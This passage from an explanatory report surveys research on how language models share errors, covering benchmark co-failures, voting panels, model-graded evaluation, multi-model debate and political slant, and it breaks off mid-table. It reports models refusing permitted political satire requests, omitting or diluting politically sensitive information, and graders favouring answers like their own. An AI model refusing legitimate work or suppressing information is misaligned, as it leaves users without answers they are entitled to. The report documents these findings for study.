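| MATH-Hard (harder problems of the same kind) | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% |

The 5.2% co-failure rate on MATH-500 is based on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Even the low end is far above what independent errors would produce among 67 models, and above the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. This is a real example of the earlier point that groups with the same pairwise correlations can have different co-failure rates.

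Guessing can explain why the models never all missed the same GPQA question in the multiple-choice version. If 52 models guess independently among four options, at least one is almost certain to be right. The free-response version has no options to guess from, but it also used fewer models, which makes it more likely that all of them will be wrong. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of guessing.

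Grading is another source of uncertainty in the 12.7% co-failure rate. Five language models judged whether each free response matched the reference answer, and the majority decided. The rate would have been 24.1% if all five judges had to accept an answer for it to count as correct, and 3.8% if only one had to.

Chen counted a co-failure whenever every model got a question wrong, even if the wrong answers differed, so a co-failure is not always a false agreement.

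### Choosing models from different companies

Kim and colleagues found only a modest link between sharing a developer and making the same errors. Newer models show a similar pattern. Among 15 models that Chen tested on a mix of subjects, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Among the models Kohli tested, the two from OpenAI had a correlation of 0.44, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60.

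In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families also reduces false agreement. They had 15 open models from five families, including the obsolete GPT-J, judge true and false claims from five datasets. Their main comparison used probes instead of the models' written answers. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

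With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

One reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in pairs from different families, which raised the error rate of those pairs. But the gain remained small when the researchers kept only the three families with several models. For the first kind of probe, false agreement then divided as follows:

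| Share of false claims | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly has a limited effect. The one-point gain also disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so the particular models and task matter far more than whether the models come from the same family.

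These results may not carry over exactly to chatbots' written answers. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with written answers and found error correlations of 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers, so the overlap in errors is not limited to probes. The probes produced less false agreement, but only because they were more accurate.

### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, reports a test of 15 models on 305 new multiple-choice questions written by law students and lawyers. The models ranged from Cohere's Command R of August 2024 to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none could search the web. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

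Even with the weak models included, the average accuracy was about 75%, and a majority vote of 15 models with these accuracies would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. The vote did worse because the models tended to miss the same questions and choose the same wrong option.

The 87% noted earlier, the rate at which failing models chose the same wrong option, is not directly comparable with the 60% from Kim and colleagues, which comes from pairs of models. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, that measure would be at least 50% for any question that only two models missed, even if they gave different answers.

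Only five questions were missed by all 15 models. One depended on a document the models had not received, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. In the other two, the correct option was "none" or "both", and models tended to prefer a specific answer.

The researchers also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the groups reflected ability more than company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was grouped more closely with Gemini than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the comparison included correct answers, and two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so this result does not show that strong models share errors.

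### Shared errors when one model grades another

Shared errors also make models less reliable at grading each other. Kim and colleagues had models grade others without an answer key, by comparing each answer with the one the grader would have given. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers correct when they matched their own. They also gave too little credit to more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they would have missed.

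Goel and colleagues found the same kind of favoritism when models graded written answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine graders in the study gave better marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. The effect also appeared between models from different families.

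### Faulty answer keys and hard questions

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of these, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

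Bradley considers such cases exceptional. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and on most of these they did not all choose the same option. But faulty answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two models that each miss 5% of the other questions independently will share about 2 real errors, and the faulty keys will add about 20 apparent ones. If each model misses 40% instead, they will share about 157 real errors, so the 20 will make little difference.

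Many of the models that Goel and colleagues studied missed about half the questions or more, so faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain much of the trend they found. Other studies also show that faulty keys don't fully explain shared errors. Chen used only programming problems where the grading software had accepted a known solution, and 18 models still all failed the same 5 of 63 problems. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on simple statements with almost no labeling mistakes and found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors in their written answers.

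Models may also fail together because a question is hard, even if they haven't learned the same falsehood. Kohli estimated how well the nine models would have done if their errors were independent among questions of similar difficulty. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the accuracy expected from independent models and the group's actual accuracy. With finer difficulty levels, it explained at most about a third of the gap on any of the three sets of sentences. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question that people find easy may be hard for a model.

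Goel and colleagues instead defined hard questions as those that few models answered correctly. Similarity between models was about the same at every level of difficulty and rose only slightly for the hardest questions. Difficulty alone also cannot explain why models choose the same wrong option, unless one wrong option is especially tempting.

Bradley's experiments suggest that a model can favor some answer options even without seeing the question. He gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without the passages they were based on, and asked each 1,200 times. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still strongly favored particular answers when he showed it only the options. If other models have similar preferences, the wording of the options could cause some of the matches on multiple-choice tests. The wording could not explain matches on open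 questions, which have no options, such as the 104 invented package names that Churilov found in the output of all five models he tested.

### Training data, post-training and copying

Some direct evidence suggests that similar post-training contributes to shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions than among base models. The base versions of Falcon3 7B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity of 0.04, compared with 0.17 for the instruction-trained versions. The researchers suggest that developers may have used similar collections of example answers.

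The researchers also tested whether a different architecture would make errors less alike. Most language models are transformers, but one version of Falcon3 uses an alternative design called Mamba. This version was more similar to the Falcon3 transformer than to transformers from other companies, which the researchers take as a sign that architecture matters less than training data and post-training. Yet the instruction-trained Mamba model had a similarity of 0.07 with Llama, compared with 0.17 for the Falcon3 transformer. A different architecture may therefore help somewhat, though one model is too few to be sure.

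Post-training cannot be the only cause, because similarity also rose with accuracy among base models. Shared pretraining text is a likely reason. Companies collect much of their text from the same public sources, so their models can lack the same rare facts and fail on the same questions. The models can also learn the same popular misconceptions, which would explain why they give the same wrong answers. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different text, so they cannot measure how much of the overlap comes from pretraining.

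Errors could also pass from one model to another, because developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers. Collections of ChatGPT conversations such as WildChat make this easy. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid this problem, but a model could still have been trained on answers from another company's model. The near-perfect match between the Google and Writer models could have come from this kind of training, an undisclosed common origin or an error in the leaderboard's data. Outsiders can't tell which from the answers alone, and companies seldom publish enough about their training data to let them check.

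## When does cross-checking catch errors?

Shared errors weaken cross-checking but don't make it useless. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that comparing different models exposes errors that one model repeats almost every time it is asked.

### Several models compared with one model asked repeatedly

*LLMs as a Jury* tested this on seven sets of problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the study compared ways of choosing one of the 12. One method took the answer Qwen gave most often. Another had a panel of four models (Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5) each solve the problem once, without seeing any other solution, and took the panel's most common answer.

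| Test | Problems | Qwen's most common answer | Panel's choice | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
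| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME 2024, the panel chose a correct solution to 17 problems, while Qwen's most common answer was right on 11. Qwen had written no correct solution to the other 13 problems, so the panel chose a correct solution whenever there was one. The gain on GPQA was small enough to be due to chance.

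The panel's advantage doesn't seem to come only from having members stronger than Qwen. The gain on AIME 2024 was the same 20 points when DeepSeek wrote the solutions instead. When the study compared panels of equal size and average accuracy, different models still beat one model asked repeatedly by 12.5 to 16.7 points on that exam. Even when Qwen was asked 32 times, its most common answer was right on 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 70.0% for the majority answer from the four models asked once each.

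The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. By the formula given earlier, four answers from different companies' models are worth about 1.7 independent votes, and four answers from one model about 1.3. Cross-checking can therefore work better than asking one model repeatedly, even when the models' errors overlap a great deal.

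*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that repeating a question can reveal little about whether a model's answer is correct. Ding analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all GPQA cases, so trusting only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate by only four percentage points.

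GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is long out of date, and the participants did not ask it to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's error rate among consistent answers from 39% to 28%. But an exploratory check of newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

A model can be consistently wrong because it is biased toward a particular wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found that such stable biases could account for 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers on GPQA. The range was 59% to 78% on AIME, where the model has to write a number instead of choosing an option.

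### The shared-error floor

All members of a panel can also agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* calls the share of questions where this happens the "shared-error floor."

Suppose that one wrong answer is especially tempting, and that a model that gets the question wrong gives this answer with probability s. For M models,

shared-error floor = s^M × chance that all M models are wrong

The earlier pair of models with a correlation of 0.4 are both wrong on 4.6% of questions, so an s of 0.7 gives a floor of 0.7² × 4.6%, or about 2.3%. Under the study's statistical model, which assumes that the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between questions, four such language models are all wrong on 2.0% of questions, and the floor falls to 0.7⁴ × 2.0%, or about 0.5%. On yes/no questions s is 1, so the floor for four models is the full 2.0%.

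The measured floor was zero on both AIME exams and 0.4% on MATH-500, but 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. The two AIME exams have only 60 problems in total, so their true floor could be as high as about 5%. Mathematics does not always have a lower floor than science, since the floor on OlympiadBench was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA.

These are shares of all questions, and the risk to someone who trusts a unanimous answer can be much higher. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, the models agreed on only about 13% of the questions and were unanimously wrong on 3.0%, so almost a quarter of their unanimous answers were wrong. Some of these errors came from a shared habit, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

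The panel's majority answer was right on only 36.9% of GPQA questions, while GPT-4.1, an older model, scored 48% in Ding's data. Something in the set-up may have held the panel back, and models that did better could have a different floor.

### Disagreement as a warning

A user may only want to know whether an answer needs checking. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a warning for this purpose. A second model processes the first model's answer and assigns a probability to each token. Low probabilities produce a strong warning.

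The researchers scored the method by, in effect, picking one wrong answer and one right answer at random and checking which got the stronger warning. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the wrong answer got the stronger warning 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% when the warning came from the first model's own uncertainty. Chance would give 50%. A model that is confident in a wrong answer shows little uncertainty, but another model may still give that answer a low probability.

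Most chatbot users can't see these probabilities, but they can compare answers. Gorbett and Jana also tested this comparison and two other warnings. The table covers pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points. Ties count as half.

| Warning | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without a passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second model gives a different answer | 76% | 78% | 79% | 90% |
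| The second model gives the answer a low probability | 75% | 68% | 76% | 62% |
| The first model's answers vary over ten tries | 61% | 75% | 80% | 73% |
| The second model, when asked, doubts the answer | 52% | 51% | 53% | 60% |

One answer from a second model was a better sign of error than ten from the first on three of the four tests. The second model's greater accuracy may explain part of this. All the models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The surprise score also fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For Mistral and Qwen models of nearly equal accuracy, it ranked wrong answers as more suspicious than correct ones only 42% of the time on trivia questions, worse than chance.

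With a larger group of models, the size of the majority helps indicate whether its answer is right. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, from very small ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the most common answer was right, a median of 88% of the models had chosen it. When it was wrong, the median was 56%. On one question, however, at least 80% of the models chose the same wrong answer.

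The most common answer was right on 153 questions, compared with 148 for the best single model. The researchers then gave every model the same report, which software had compiled from a radiology reference source. The models' average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, and the best model got 154 right, but the most common answer was right on only 149. The models strongly agreed on a wrong answer on three questions instead of one. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the concern that a shared source makes models' errors more alike. Chatbots that search the web and find the same page could have this problem.

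Some of the most favorable results come from a panel of models at Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from different companies three prompts each, for a total of 21 judges, and had them check labels for 12,726 products. For example, if a laptop stand's title mentions a silver finish, the label "color: silver" is correct, "color: black" is incorrect, and a label giving its weight cannot be verified. The majority vote was right on 95.0% of the labels and was more accurate than any single judge.

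However, the panel helped decide which labels counted as right. Software had assigned the original labels, and the researchers accepted 89% of them without human review because the panel's majority agreed. They had an expert check 400 of the accepted labels. The expert overturned none of the 100 on which the judges were unanimous and 12 of the 300 on which they were split. The expert's check is better evidence that unanimity is reliable on this task, although a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of about 3%.

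The judges achieved this with only about 2.6 effective votes, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.36. Using different models helped more than rewording the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were right on 91.8% of the labels, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

### Why studies reach different conclusions

Kohli's nine-model vote barely beat its best member, and Chen found questions that dozens of models all missed. Neither result contradicts the gains above, because much depends on what a study compares the group with. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* makes this easy to see. It tested teams drawn from 15 open models on 11 sets of questions, collecting about 40 answers per question. These came either from all the team's members in equal numbers or from one member alone. For 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, the average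 gain was:

| Team compared with | Relative gain in accuracy | Teams that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Its best member | 1.3% | 92% |
| Its median member | 3.7% | 99% |
| Its worst member | 9.7% | 100% |

All three rows describe the same answers, so a researcher could report a large or small gain depending on the comparison. The best member is a demanding comparison because it was identified using the answer key. A user who doesn't know which model is best for a question should expect a gain closer to the one over the median member. But someone with good evidence that one model is much stronger on a subject may do better by relying on that model.

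The method of combining answers also matters. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a program on about 3,200 questions with known answers to decide which of three small models to believe. The program beat the best model by 4.6 percentage points and a majority vote by 8.1, so the majority vote was 3.5 points worse than the best model. A user with no record of the models' past answers can't train such a program.

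A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member when members differ greatly in ability, even if their errors are independent. Three models that are each right 85% of the time reach 93.9% by majority vote. If one is right 95% of the time and the other two 80%, their average is still 85%, but the vote reaches 94.4%, slightly below the best member, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* warns that this can happen on specialized topics, where only one model may know the answer and the others may share a hallucination.

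The same study found that strong models gained more from being combined than weak ones did. This is surprising, since Goel and colleagues found that stronger models make more similar errors. The study suggests that a strong model also repeats its own mistakes more consistently, so asking it again reveals fewer of them. A second model could then be a better check than asking the same model again, even if the two models' errors are more alike.

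The effect of answer format is less clear. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes its high floor on MMLU-Pro to the multiple-choice format. But MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options and GPQA questions have four, so chance matches should be more common on GPQA, yet the floor there was much lower. The subject matter, or the appeal of particular wrong options, must explain part of the difference.

Finally, disagreement among models can be a useful warning even when their combined answer is no better than a single model's. On GPQA, the four-model panel's choice was hardly more accurate than Qwen's most common answer, but the panel's unanimous answers were right about twice as often as its answers overall. However, a user who investigated every disagreement would have had to look up 87% of the questions.

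### Asking one model to review another

Gorbett and Jana found that asking the second model whether an answer was right worked little better than chance, while having it answer the question itself worked well. They recorded only how strongly the reviewing model favored "yes", with no written reasoning, so a more careful review could do better. Having a model review its own answers has a similar weakness. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Qwen scored its own 12 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. The solution it scored highest was right on 30.0% of the problems, less often than its most common answer.

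*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) tested stronger reviewers on 3,241 computer programs written by other models. Seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2.6, each judged, without running a program, whether it was correct. Their majority was right 82.4% of the time. Judging each program by running about the first fifth of its tests was right 87.6% of the time. The full set of tests served as the answer key, which favors this method, but the result still shows how much a check against something other than a model's opinion can add.

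In one case, a program counted the whole numbers with a given number of digits that start or end with 1. Its formula was correct, but the reviewers rejected it by four votes to three, and one of them supplied a mistaken derivation. The program passed the tests because they depend only on its output, which a persuasive argument can't change.

Close votes were a useful warning in Shu's experiment. The majority was wrong on 38% of the programs that split the reviewers four to three, and on 14% of the others. Running the tests only after a close vote, and letting the result replace one of the majority's votes, raised overall accuracy to 85.6%. However, close votes were much less common and accounted for only 199 of the panel's 569 errors, so a user who checked only those programs would have missed almost two-thirds of the errors.

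### Letting models discuss the question

Debate could correct errors that a vote can't, since a model with the right answer can explain it to the others, but it could also spread a mistake. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories of which effect should prevail. Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. Choi and colleagues prove that, if the participants are alike and update their views according to the answers they see, debate does not change their average chance of being right. For example, if two of three participants are right and each then copies an answer at random, each has a two-thirds chance of being right, which equals the group's average before the debate. Debate helps only if participants are more likely to adopt the right answer than the share of participants who already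 hold it would predict.

Early studies often compared debate with a single answer, which counts the benefit of collecting several answers as a benefit of debate. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), a majority vote without discussion raised the average accuracy of a small Qwen model from 72.1% to 76.9% across seven tests. The study concludes that voting accounts for most of the gain attributed to debate.

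In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking time. Three copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers over three rounds. In one version, the copies read one another's answers. In the other, each saw only its own. The researchers repeated this with three models and measured accuracy on questions with known answers.

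Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for two of the models but showed no clear gain for the third. However, the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with debate than with separate revision. In a longer experiment on questions on which the copies had initially disagreed, 12 rounds of debate left them with 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after separate revision. Nearly all the groups that debated ended in agreement, but by then their agreement provided little more evidence than one model's answer.

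Most of these agreements started from a majority. When two copies agreed at first and the debate ended unanimously, the group adopted their answer 73% to 83% of the time. The copies also often changed their answers before working through the arguments. The researchers stopped copies that were going to change their answer right after they had read the others' messages, and made them answer at once. Between 49% and 65% already gave the new answer, so the explanation they would have written next could not have caused the change.

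Different models can also mislead one another. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether proposed answers were correct. Qwen3-4B was right 87.8% of the time alone, but 84.5% of the time after debating with two weaker Qwen models. When three copies of Qwen3-4B debated and disagreed at first, a copy that started with the right verdict abandoned it in 35% to 40% of cases.

Stronger models resist a mistaken majority better, though not reliably. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time when the majority was wrong, and GPT-5-mini did so 30.0% of the time. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of the groups. When the majority was right, the models in it kept the right answer over 97% of the time. Debate among models like these mostly preserves the majority's initial answer.

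Some debates between different models do help. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect. When they initially disagreed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it spoiled right ones. Qwen3 was more likely to keep its correct answers than DeepSeek-R1, which changed its answers more readily. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports a smaller gain on GPQA, where a structured debate among different models scored 54.04% and a vote among independent models scored 52.53%. Those percentages match 107 and 104 correct answers out of 198, a difference of three questions.

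Instructions to care about accuracy do not stop participants from switching from right answers to wrong ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), researchers told participants that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. This did not significantly reduce these switches, and in many cases they became more frequent.

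## Does comparing models expose political slant?

The experiments on voting, review and debate used questions with known answers, on which accurate models tend to agree. Contested questions of values have no such answers. If five models answer that a city should limit rents, they may simply share a political slant, so their agreement doesn't show that the policy is good.

Suppose a reader scores each answer from −10 (left) to 10 (right), with 0 at whatever point the reader considers neutral. Each model's score then has two parts:

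score = lean shared by all the models + the model's own deviation

Subtracting one model's score from another's removes any slant they share. Models at −5, −4 and −3 are as far apart as models at −1, 0 and 1, so a user who looks only at the differences can't tell the two groups apart. Choosing the middle answer doesn't help, since the middle of −5, −4 and −3 is −4.

Models sometimes share a political slant. Americans of both parties rated nearly all of 24 models as left-leaning. Comparing those models could have shown which leaned furthest, but not that nearly all of them leaned left. In the results table of Alali and colleagues, all nine models took the same side on 11 of the 24 questions, although the paper's summary gives the number as eight. All nine called American foreign policy imperialist and sided with Greece over the Aegean islands. A user who compared their answers would have seen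 no sign that either question is contested.

### Differences by region and language

Comparing models can reveal a slant that some have and others lack. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such differences without asking for political opinions. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also labeled each person with the causes that person supported or opposed, such as the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 labels.

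A single axis from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation in these averages. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell toward the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian toward the conservative end. The researchers also compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The people the American models rated more favorably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those the Chinese models rated more favorably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

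Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favorable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and the environment, while Grok was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. These models date from 2024, so their positions may have changed.

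When comparing regions, Buyl and colleagues subtracted each label's overall average rating because they were interested only in relative differences. This removes any lean shared by all the models, as does subtracting one score from another. They accept this limit because they regard neutrality as a political idea with no agreed definition.

### Refusals, omissions and false statements

Refusals are the easiest difference to notice. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They held 100 separate conversations with nearly every model. When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

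The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to be the main cause. But the study cannot prove that Chinese regulation is the main cause, and most of its models date from 2023. Not all newer models avoid criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) gave 19 models 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower than on other political topics.

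False statements are also easy to expose if another model answers correctly. One Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A user who saw a correct answer beside it would notice the conflict and could check an encyclopedia. Pan and Xu classified 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. These figures also include answers that left out the key facts, and some of the errors may be ordinary hallucinations.

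Omissions are harder to find. According to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek returned an error or a blank on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics, but its answers often left out or diluted information that appeared in its reasoning. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that models deflected in 23% of Chinese-language political answers and 2% of English ones, for example by sending the user to official channels. Counting only outright refusals would miss both kinds of answer.

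Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared 14 models' descriptions of political figures to detect omissions. They recorded whether each description mentioned, for instance, that the person had committed a war crime. If at least 80% of the models mentioned it, the researchers counted its absence from another model's description as an omission. By this test, GPT-4o left out a crime for 9% of the relevant figures from one group of developed countries, so omissions are not confined to Chinese models.

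The 80% rule can't detect an omission that many models share. If five of the 14 models leave out a crime, only 64% mention it, so none of the five counts as having omitted it. The models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 figures born in China, which left little to test on a subject where suppression seemed especially likely. Most of the 14 models were Western, so the rest were judged against what Western models usually mention.

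Chinese and American models can also share a pattern of refusals. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about places where the law permits such criticism or authorities seldom punish it, such as Britain, Chile and Taiwan, and 34% of requests about five countries that actively punish it, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. The Board could not determine the cause, but it sent every request in English from Australia, so the users' location and language can't explain the difference.

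Changing the leader's name in a request is a better test of slant than asking another model. If several models refuse to write a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, a user might conclude that the request is improper. But some models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders when refusing the Board's requests, then wrote the same kind of flyer about King Charles or President Trump.

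### How much variety several models provide

Users may also consult several models to get a range of views. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much answers vary by asking 25 models 100 open questions, 50 times each. Software scored how close in meaning two answers were, from about 0.1 for answers to unrelated questions to 1 for identical texts. The average score for answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in their advertisements for iPhone cases.

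Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the similarity, because two answers to the same question share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, one model may compare it to a river and another to a thief. Pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, almost as high as some of the averages that Jiang and colleagues reported. But the shared subject and format explain only part of the effect, because answers to the same question scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. People have also long compared time to a river, but neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

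Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by three companies, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. The 617 answers that gave a single metaphor were only as varied as a set of 1.86 equally common metaphors. Most of the rarer metaphors appeared only in answers that listed several. Asking one model for a list may therefore add more variety than asking another model for one answer. Telling the models to be original made the wording more varied but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

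Few of these questions were political, so the figures can't be used to predict how many views a user will find on immigration or taxes. They are still a reason to count distinct arguments rather than answers, since ten models may give the same argument in different words.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks three models, in separate conversations, whether the city should adopt a proposal to limit rent increases to 3% a year. Model A opposes the limit, Model B supports it and Model C sets out both sides. The user splits these invented answers into parts:

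| Part of the answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: share of the city's households that rent | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Fact: effect on the supply of rental housing | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Value judgment: whose interests come first | People looking for a home | Current tenants | Takes no position |
| Possible omission: the proposal exempts new buildings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
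| Possible omission: the city could subsidize poor tenants instead | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Comparing the models' answers tests their factual claims in the usual way. The models disagree about the share of households that rent, which the user can look up in official statistics. Their agreement about supply is some evidence that their claim about it is true.

The comparison shows only that the value judgment involves a choice. The answers from Models A and B agree about supply but reach opposite conclusions because they give priority to different people. If two more models reached A's conclusion, that would not prove B's wrong. A single answer also does not show that B is slanted, or that Model C, which takes no position, is neutral.

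The user learns of the exemption for new buildings only because Model C mentions it. The user can confirm it in the text of the proposal, and it may weaken the objection that the limit would discourage construction. A majority vote would discard this point because two of the three models left it out, so a fact that only one model mentions is worth checking. All three models left out subsidies. The user can't discover that omission by comparing them and needs another source, such as a statement from a group that opposes the limit.

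### Ways to widen the comparison

Adding models from other countries is the most thoroughly tested way to find more differences. Among the nine models that Alali and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek answered that China respects the rights of minorities, and only DeepSeek defended China's position in the South China Sea. Including DeepSeek in a comparison would have alerted a user to the dispute. But an eight-to-one split among models is poor evidence about conditions in Xinjiang. Human rights documentation is a better source.

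Models from one country are not interchangeable. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a research institute in Slovakia, describes a test of four Chinese models on 40 topics in 36 countries, with Taiwan analyzed separately. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to praise for China's Communist Party. The table gives the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which material about China substantially displaced the country in question:

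| Model | English | Mandarin |
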